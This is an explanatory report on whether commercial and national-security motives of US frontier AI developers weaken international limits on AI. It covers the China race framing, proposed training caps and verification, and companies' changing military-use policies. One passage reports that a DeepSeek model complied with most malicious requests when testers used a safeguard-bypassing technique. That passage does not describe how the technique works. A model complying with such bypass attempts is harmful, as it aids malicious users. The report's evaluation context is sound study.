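# AI Companies, the Race with China and Defense Contracts: Do Profit and Security Motives Together Undermine International Restraint?

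## What are the two motives, and what counts as defection?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyze documents and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They all earn money from their models, and since 2024 several have also sold them to the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). If countries ever agree to limit AI, the limits will apply to companies whose investors and government may both want the work to continue. Whether that makes a country more likely to break the agreement depends on why investors and the government want the work to continue, and on what breaking the agreement would involve.

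### Why companies build the leading models

Governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, but companies developed frontier AI, largely because they can sell it. Training a leading model takes a very large number of specialized chips, which companies can pay for with investors' money and with revenue from businesses and ordinary users. A government that wanted to match them would have to fund the work from its budget and hire from the same small pool of engineers.

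Chip ownership gives a rough picture of the result. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Some of the big owners rent out their chips instead of training models themselves, so the count doesn't show who trains models on them. Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, that only a few companies, and the governments of the countries where they are based, are in a position to slow AI down.

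An international agreement therefore has to work at one remove. Treaties bind states, and each state must then bind its own companies.

### Profit, security and the two combined

A company acts on the profit motive when it keeps building AI to gain revenue, investment or market share. For example, it might rush out a new coding model because a rival is taking its customers.

A state acts on the security motive when it keeps building AI because it fears a rival's military or intelligence advantage. For example, a government might pay for a model that can find flaws in foreign software because it expects its rival to have one soon.

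A combined motive exists when the same AI development serves both profit and security. Suppose a company sells one model to banks, which use it to repair their systems, and to an intelligence agency, which uses it to break into other people's systems. A cap on training the next version would deny the company a new product and the state a new capability.

US officials have reasoned this way in public. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American AI labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that argument, the companies' commercial lead also defends the country. Bessent's remark is good evidence of how one senior official thinks but no evidence of what drives the companies,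 and motives are in any case hard to read from statements. An executive may sincerely fear a Chinese lead, and an official may care about growth and tax receipts as much as about weapons.

### What restraint could look like

Restraint means a limit on building or using AI that a country or company accepts, by agreement or on its own. The most detailed proposals cap the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty of this type. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and inspectors would track AI chips to check that members comply. In a summary under the same title, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026) describes thresholds above which signatories would monitor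 or prohibit training.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better training data and algorithms would keep improving AI models even under a cap on computation. This is one reason the draft treaty would also restrict some kinds of research, though this restriction is harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check it.

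Countries or companies could also agree to a pause, in which they stop training more capable models for a set time. A milder version is pacing, or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026.

Bans on particular uses of AI do not restrict how models are trained. For example, states might prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. A company can also ban uses through its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models.

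The profit and security motives affect use bans and training caps differently. A company that accepts a ban on one use loses the customers who wanted that use, while a cap on training affects everything it hopes to sell. A state can promise to keep a human in charge of its weapons and still race to build the most capable model. Willingness to accept a use ban is therefore weak evidence that a company or state would accept a cap.

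### Three forms of defection

Defection is a term from game theory, where a player defects by abandoning cooperation for an advantage. Applied to limits on AI, it takes three forms:

- **Breaking a limit.** A signatory trains a model above the agreed cap, openly or in a hidden facility.
- **Refusing to join.** A state with the ability to build frontier AI stays outside the agreement.
- **Failing to enforce.** A state signs, and then lets its own companies exceed the cap.

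The word carries no verdict. A state may have sound reasons to stay out of a badly designed treaty.

Withdrawal is hard to classify because many treaties permit it. A state that leaves after giving proper notice has not broken the treaty, but it ends up in the same position as one that never joined, so its withdrawal counts as refusal. Finke describes how this might happen under a training cap. A country outside the agreement that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center, and the signatories want to withdraw so that they can stay ahead. Finke recommends a four-month notice period for this situation because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. Even lawful exits cause disputes. For example, the United Nations still does not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation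 Treaty.

Private companies matter most when a government defects by failing to enforce the agreement. This can happen without any decision to cheat. An underfunded regulator or a loose interpretation of which training runs count toward the cap would be enough, and from abroad either could look like ordinary bureaucratic slowness.

### Why the remedies differ

If a company defects for profit, the obvious remedy is to make defection unprofitable. A regulator can set fines above the expected gain, or shut the offender out of a market. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) applies market exclusion to whole countries. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The proposal builds on export controls, which already limit sales of such chips abroad. The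 risk of losing access to chips would give a government a material reason to police its own companies.

Even when they face penalties, companies still have an interest in loosening the rules. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition would raise the cap, whether or not doing so serves the condition's purpose. If the agreement expired on a fixed date, developers who doubted it would be renewed could spend the time before then preparing to scale up.

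Fines do much less against the security motive. A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive military advantage will pay the fine, or accept the sanctions, and carry on. It needs reassurance about what its rival is doing. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. On this view, the two sides don't need to trust each other if verification works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification as the processes or tools that make one party more confident that the other is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. It also sets the demanding standard that verification and enforcement should make cheating many times harder, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than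 a hundred times as long.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide inspection into monitoring known facilities, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones. They consider the first two technically feasible, because inspectors could watch declared data centers directly and a handful of firms make the essential parts of every advanced chip. Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a facility that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As algorithms improve and a dangerous training run needs less hardware, more violations would fit into buildings that satellites miss. Their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may be harder to resolve than the technical problems. Chatham House, the London think tank, judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights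 (the learned numbers that make up a model) and training processes.

The remedies overlap somewhat. Verification would also reassure a company willing to slow down if its competitors did, though it would not replace the lost sales. Penalties of any kind look weak against great powers, and Finke expects reputation to be signatories' main reason to comply unless they gain some technical means of shutting down one another's training. Enforcement is harder still when the government that should levy the fine also wants the product, and the argument that the two motives compound starts from this problem.

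### Company bans before 2024

The best-known early restraint on military AI came from a company under pressure from its own staff. Google was developing AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May, as Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. In early June an executive told employees that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

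Days later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not pursue weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms," according to Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. Google would still work with the armed forces on noncombat projects such as veterans' health care and search and rescue, as CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, and Pichai did not specify how anyone would enforce the pledge.

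Peter Asaro of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, welcomed the withdrawal as a way to slow a possible arms race in autonomous weapons. He also thought it made commercial sense, since Google's business relies on people trusting it with their data. If so, the profit motive favored restraint in this case.

OpenAI's written usage policy went further, listing "military and warfare" among prohibited uses until January 2024. But each company had adopted its ban on its own, so it could drop the ban without breaking a promise to any government. Both later loosened their rules.

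### Is there a binding limit today?

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the training of frontier AI, and the training caps described above are only proposals. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models exceed a computing threshold but does not forbid training such models.

The United States and China have come closest to each other on talks and military use of AI. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to announcements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). President Trump said he would "leave it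 exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, as Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement restrains how AI is used, and Bessent says it has "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side has explained how it will work in practice. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

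Wider forums have produced less that binds anyone:

- In July 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. The treaty sets up an institution, which is a different thing from a cap on training.
- In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.
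- The UN has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, but Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create them, told Stokel-Walker that the AI companies' recent calls for a slowdown were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run.

The closest case to an observed refusal is the talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to write binding rules. More than 100 countries wanted a binding agreement, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed one, as Mills (2026) reported in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. However, the dispute concerned weapons, and the opposition of three military powers is consistent with the security motive alone, regardless of AI companies' profits.

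Chatham House links the lack of an enforceable US-China agreement more directly to industry. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain AI companies by treaty because it hosts many of the largest ones and can regulate them at home if it chooses. This is an interpretation of American interests and does not establish that the companies caused the policy.

No state has yet had a limit on frontier training to break or leave unenforced, so the evidence on whether profit and security motives together would make defection more likely is indirect. It has to come from what companies and officials say and do now, and from older agreements that affected industries with something to lose.

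## How do AI companies invoke competition with China, and is the claim accurate?

Technology companies were warning Washington about Chinese rivals years before ChatGPT. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Since 2024, frontier developers have applied the argument to AI as a whole through race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with China that the United States must win.

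A government that believes it is in an AI race with China has a security reason to refuse limits on AI, and AI companies may have a commercial reason to want it to refuse. This overlap is a good reason to check the claim of a race against the evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false.

### What the companies said between 2024 and 2026

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States and its allies would lead in AI or authoritarian governments would. He warned that the American lead was not guaranteed and pointed to China's stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030. He called for stronger security at AI companies, help with building data centers and power plants, and clearer rules on exports and foreign investment. At that point he still combined this race framing with support for international oversight, proposing new institutions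 to set norms and suggesting the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as one model.

Amodei took up the theme that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity. He proposed an "entente," a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from adversaries. It would then share the benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991," in which democracies would keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this hope within what it calls the dominance doctrine, the view that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else.

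In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to leading American ones on some tasks at a low reported cost. Many people asked whether American export controls on chips had failed. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that the controls now mattered even more. He wrote that when training becomes cheaper, companies spend the savings on training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI that outperformed almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion worth.

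On this reasoning, well-enforced controls would determine whether China had such systems at all. Amodei thought that if China did have them, it might direct more talent and money to military uses than the United States would, and take the lead. He called for tighter controls, including a ban on selling China the H20, a less powerful Nvidia chip that was still legal to export. He also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and that the controls were meant to prevent Chinese military dominance while letting China benefit from AI in science and medicine.

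Two months later the companies had a formal occasion to make requests. President Trump had ordered an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance," and the White House invited comments. Abiri quotes the replies at length:

- OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030." It argued that state AI laws could hinder American competitiveness and undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It also asked the government to protect developers' ability to train on copyrighted works, on the ground that Chinese developers would use such data anyway.
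- Google described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy. It asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and it too favored copyright exceptions for training.
- Anthropic pointed to China's efforts to build powerful AI with both civilian and military uses. It wanted the government to be able to test any powerful model quickly, to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and to make more energy available. Without that energy, it warned, American developers might have to move abroad, where authoritarian governments were already courting them.

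The wording of these replies is weak evidence of what the companies believed, because Trump's order had already made dominance the goal. Google approvingly quoted the order's language back to the White House.

Anthropic's Amodei went further in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranked the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power or repress people. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He opposed any sale of chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to China, and compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

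The same essay applies race framing to international restraint. Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable." Even if every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, he expected authoritarian countries to carry on. He saw room only for a slight moderation. If democracies denied chips to autocracies for a few years, they would gain a buffer, which they could spend on building AI more carefully. (By September he was calling for pacing.)

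Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, made the buffer a goal. It describes two futures for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese models and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread worldwide because they are cheaper. To reach the first, Anthropic asked the US government to close gaps in the export controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and promote American AI abroad. Anthropic cautions that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line, but the paper uses the word and still frames AI development as a race, since it treats an American lead as essential.

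In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* combined the case against China with a case for binding regulation at home. An outside body would test the most powerful models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Abroad, democracies would share chips with one another, deny them to adversaries, and try to make their coalition attractive enough that other countries would accept its standards. Amodei wrote that ideally the whole world would join.

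### Who would gain from the requests?

Most of these requests would help the companies that made them. The table infers the effects from how developers earn money.

| Request | Who made it | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer state rules, or a federal law that overrides them | OpenAI and Google, 2025 | Gain: lower compliance costs and faster launches |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted works | OpenAI and Google, 2025 | Gain: fewer license fees and lawsuits |
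| More energy and data centers | Altman, 2024; Anthropic, 2025 | Gain: more computing power to train models and serve customers |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Amodei, 2024 to 2026; Anthropic, 2026 | Probable gain: weaker Chinese competitors |
| Action against copying of American models | Anthropic, 2026 | Gain: protection for its main product |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | Anthropic, 2026 | Gain: new customers |
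| Stronger security at AI companies | Altman, 2024; Amodei, 2026 | Cost now, with some protection against theft |
| Mandatory testing, with a government power to block models | Amodei, 2026 | Cost: delayed or lost products |

Anthropic's support for export controls on chips is weak evidence of whether security or profit motivates it more, because the costs fall on other companies in the industry. Nvidia loses sales to China when the government tightens the controls, and has argued against tightening them. Anthropic buys chips, so it loses nothing directly and gains if its Chinese competitors run short. It would have a reason to support the controls whether it feared the Chinese military or competition from cheaper Chinese chatbots.

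Mandatory testing is the clearest case of a request that would cost Anthropic money. Even so, critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, The Decoder reported after the January essay. Testing rules could have that effect if small companies couldn't afford to comply. However, two of the state laws that Anthropic has supported, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which weakens the charge for start-ups. The charge is more plausible for large rivals that test their models less than Anthropic does, because they would have to change more.

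Little policy follows from the China argument alone, since a person can believe that China is a dangerous rival and still want strict regulation of American developers. OpenAI and Google used the argument in 2025 to call for lighter rules, while Amodei used it in 2026 alongside a proposal to let the government block his own company's products.

### The argument in Congress

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined how lawmakers received this kind of argument. The study covered six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The hearings' subjects ranged from general principles for regulation to journalism and election deepfakes. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, coded the testimony statement by statement, and grouped the coded passages into themes.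 Industry witnesses and senators kept returning to the ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies serve the nation by building it.

Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism," which covers more than rivalry with China. Christina Montgomery of IBM, for example, asked Congress for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI so that the rules would not hinder innovation, and Altman wanted new laws to spare small companies and open-source projects. Leach reads both requests as appeals to American ideals of free markets and enterprise.

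Other speakers referred to foreign rivals. Rijul Gupta, the head of DeepMedia, warned against adopting China's state-driven approach to regulation. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, wanted Congress to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead." Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party, and asked how the United States could promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

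The theme of inevitability may matter more for international limits. At the second hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen and compared the industry to a gold rush. Abiri quotes Amodei, who testified at the same hearing, as arguing that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values."

Leach concludes that industry representatives laid out the nationalist argument and that senators then took it up. The quotations show both groups reasoning in similar ways, but they don't establish who persuaded whom. Coons made his remark at the first hearing, months before Dally or Gupta testified. Leach also gives representative examples instead of counting how often each theme appeared, so the study doesn't establish how dominant the nationalist theme was. The figures for industry's presence are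 also inconsistent: Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed as purely technology industry and another three as partly so.

The argument was common in Congress by 2025. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing that year, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and avoid European-style regulation. In May the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race. The ban did not become law.

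### How close is China?

The claim that China is close behind has good support. Abiri relies on Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The best American model's lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% by February 2025.

These percentages are easy to misread because Arena scores work like chess ratings, where the difference between two scores predicts how often one side will win. If the leader is ahead by *d* points, its expected share of the votes is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). If top models score around 1,350 points, a lead of 9.3% is about 125 points, and users would prefer the American model about 67% of the time. A lead of 1.7% is about 23 points, and they would prefer it about 53% of the time. On this rough conversion, a clear preference had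 shrunk to one that an ordinary user would hardly notice. But votes measure what people like in a chat, and the gap could be much wider in a skill such as finding flaws in software.

The American lead also narrowed on tests with right and wrong answers. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, it fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of that narrowing may come from the tests themselves, because an exam can't show which of two models is better when both answer nearly every question correctly.

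Estimating the lead in months avoids this difficulty but takes more judgment. In January 2025 Amodei thought that DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1, came close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the best American systems "at least several months" ahead and cautioned that such estimates were uncertain. As of December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remain some months behind the strongest American models. The lead has therefore lasted almost two years without clearly growing.

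Comparisons of public models could misstate the gap because they leave out models that companies hold back. Anthropic, for example, at first gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own. The January 2025 and May 2026 estimates also come from Anthropic and its chief executive, who want tighter export controls. That interest could bias the estimates in either direction, since a narrow gap makes the threat look urgent and a wide one makes the existing controls look effective.

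China's military also uses AI. According to Anthropic, the People's Liberation Army is buying commercially developed AI systems and has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. Anthropic also cites China's use of facial recognition and other surveillance in Xinjiang. These examples support the view that a more capable Chinese model would soon have military and police uses, but they don't show that China is on course to take the lead.

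### Can a lead last?

Abiri accepts that China is close and thinks this undermines the case for deregulation. Abiri's target is the "Regulation Sacrifice," the idea that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. The idea makes sense only if three premises all hold:

1. A burst of speed can produce a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules cause delays or costs large enough to matter in the race.
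3. The security a country gains by being first outweighs the new dangers of moving fast with few rules.

Abiri rejects all three and gives the most data on the first. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. But the gap between the two countries' models still narrowed, which Abiri attributes to how quickly AI knowledge spreads. The price of running a model fell 280-fold in about two years, developers released 65.7% of new foundation models openly in 2023, and researchers took their expertise with them when they changed employers.

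Anthropic has another explanation for this closeness. It argues that Chinese developers keep up by smuggling in restricted chips, using such chips remotely in data centers outside China, and distilling stronger models, which means collecting large numbers of their answers and training a new model to imitate them. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have created thousands of fraudulent accounts for distillation. On smuggling, it cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

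The two sides disagree in a similar way about DeepSeek's low costs. Abiri contrasts the $6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on training with roughly $100 million at American competitors, but notes that DeepSeek's full development costs were probably much higher. Amodei argued in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model was due around then. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had produced it first.

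America's advantage in hardware might turn into a long lead in models if governments can stop knowledge and chips from spreading. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's count of chip ownership also points to a large American advantage. But if techniques and researchers keep moving despite government efforts, the lead in models may stay small even with a large lead in chips.

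The record so far slightly favors Abiri. In January 2025 Amodei expected the difference in chips to grow greatly, and Anthropic believes it is now growing. Yet sixteen months later the company still described a lead in models of at least several months, not years. Anthropic can answer that the controls had too many loopholes to show their full effect. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because a small lead can then be attributed to loopholes and a large one to the controls.

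A lead might also last because AI speeds up AI research. The leader would use its best model to build the next one, and each step would increase its advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of "mere months" could then be decisive, because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined this scenario in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). As Amadori and colleagues quote him, the strong version assumes that AI can accelerate AI research and that, past a certain point, the leader can keep or widen its advantage indefinitely. He accepted that such a turning point was plausible but disputed that two governments were already racing toward it. He saw little evidence that China's leaders had made such a system their goal, and he warned that talk of a race could help start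 one.

The assumption about research already looks partly true. Amodei wrote that by June 2026, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. But nobody has yet shown that a leader can keep the resulting advantage to itself. If rivals can copy a model's answers, steal its weights or hire the people who built it, they gain something from each of the leader's advances. Abiri's measurements end in early 2025, so this pattern may have changed since.

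### What do safety rules cost?

The evidence on Abiri's second premise is thinner on both sides. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty, and that companies report benefits from well-designed governance. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges. One review found that these rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. A frontier developer is in a different position from a carmaker under emissions standards, because if its lead over a Chinese rival is six months, a three-month delay for testing would use up half of it.

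Amodei, who favors regulation, warns that when Anthropic has tried to set safety requirements in advance, rules that matter very little have tended to take up most of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He estimates that, in a likely case, 95% of the work is wasted. To avoid this, he proposes limiting mandatory testing to a few specific dangers.

How much a rule slows AI companies also depends heavily on the type of rule. A law that requires companies to publish their safety procedures takes some staff time. Testing before release can delay a product, although the developer may be able to use the model internally in the meantime. A cap on training stops the developer from building the next model. If the United States acts alone, the argument that rules would let China catch up is therefore strongest against training caps and weakest against disclosure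 requirements. An agreement that held China to the same cap would slow both countries, and the argument would then depend on whether China complied.

### Does being first make a country safer?

Abiri argues against the third premise by looking at three periods that Amodei described to Congress in 2023. In the near term, weak rules make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier. In the medium term, models could help small groups build biological weapons. In the long term, countries racing each other could deploy systems that nobody can control. In each case, a country that removed its safeguards to gain a few months would soon face rivals with the same capabilities and would have fewer protections at home.

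The best reply is that a lead of a few months can help defenders even if it doesn't last. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a strong example of the value of a short lead, but it does little to support deregulation. Defenders gained time because Anthropic gave the model to selected partners instead of releasing it generally, and a rule requiring such caution could have had the same effect.

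Anthropic also thinks a larger lead would make caution easier. When Chinese rivals are close behind, it argues, American companies feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments become reluctant to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. A US government test center also found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

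This reasoning depends on the United States using any lead it gains to improve safety. But American companies also compete with each other, and one that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of a rival in California. Amodei answers that a common legal framework would govern competition among companies in the democracies. In January 2026 he conceded that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals of this kind.

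Outside the companies, experts disagree about whether seeking superiority is wise. In a paper collected in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that Amodei's coalition strategy goes against American security interests, chiefly because nobody knows how to control the systems that the winner would build. For a critic in Current Affairs, the word "entente" recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. Seeking superiority may also backfire, because a rival that expects permanent defeat has every reason to speed up.

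### Would China ignore a limit?

The most important part of the race argument for international agreements is the prediction that China would keep building AI whatever the United States did. In January 2026, Amodei defended this prediction by citing AI's enormous economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a limit. These are good reasons to doubt an agreement based on promises alone, but weaker reasons to doubt one with working inspections. No government has yet offered China a limit on AI training backed by such inspections.

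The two governments' behavior so far is hard to interpret. According to Abiri, Washington has rejected proposals for a global pause or strict caps on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore them. Beijing endorses general principles of responsible AI but warns against any framework that might contain China's progress. Its domestic rules also allow for fast development, since its 2023 measures on generative AI apply only to products for the public. All this is equally consistent with a China that would cheat on any limit and with one that expects the United States to use limits to stay ahead. Anthropic's stated goal of a 12-to-24-month lead gives Beijing some grounds for that suspicion.

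Amodei attributes the lack of restraint to money as well as to China. In the same January essay, he wrote that AI could earn "literally trillions of dollars per year," and that with so much money at stake, it was hard to get even export controls and light regulation through American politics.

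## How did the companies' rules on military use change?

At the start of 2024, the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all banned some kinds of military work. By February 2025, each company had deleted its ban or made an exception to it. The wording of these rules is easier to compare than how the companies apply them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reports that all ten leading developers in a 2023 survey published their rules, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

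| Company and date | Rule before | Rule after | Reason given | China or democracies named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No harm to people, including by developing or using weapons | Clarity, and room for cybersecurity work with the Pentagon | Neither |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No weapons work or "battlefield management," with no exception for governments | Similar bans, but selected agencies can get different terms by contract | Helping elected governments serve people and promote peace | Neither |
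| Meta, November 2024 | No military, warfare, nuclear or espionage uses of its Llama models | Same ban, but US defense agencies and their contractors may use Llama | American security, and American leadership in open-source AI | Both |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of excluded uses; a promise of human oversight and respect for international law | Global competition, and the needs of national security customers | Democracies |
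| OpenAI, July and November 2026 | National security uses need OpenAI's approval | Approval still needed; no mass domestic surveillance, and no use of force without "appropriate human judgment" | Changes in AI, safeguards and threats | Democracies |
| xAI, January 2025 to August 2026 | No weapons of mass destruction or espionage; no general military ban | Much the same | None | Neither |

### OpenAI deletes two words

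OpenAI first changed its rules on January 10, 2024, when it removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the change two days later. Niko Felix, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He added that it wanted to pursue some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI was already working with DARPA, and it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed this.

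The Intercept asked outside experts to review the new text. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, thought it put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, found the wording vague about enforcement and objected to the timing, given the use of AI to choose targets in Gaza. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, noted that a ban on "weapons" is narrower than a ban on "military and warfare" and could leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around a weapon.

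Felix replied that the ban on developing weapons, injuring people and destroying property also applied to armed forces, but declined to say whether it covered all military use. The old ban may not have restrained much either, because in 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce that ban.

### Anthropic keeps the ban and adds exceptions

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited designing or using weapons and made no exception for armed forces or intelligence agencies. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect that June, added a clause that is still in force. The clause lets Anthropic tailor the restrictions in its contracts with certain government customers to those customers' "public mission and legal authorities," if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

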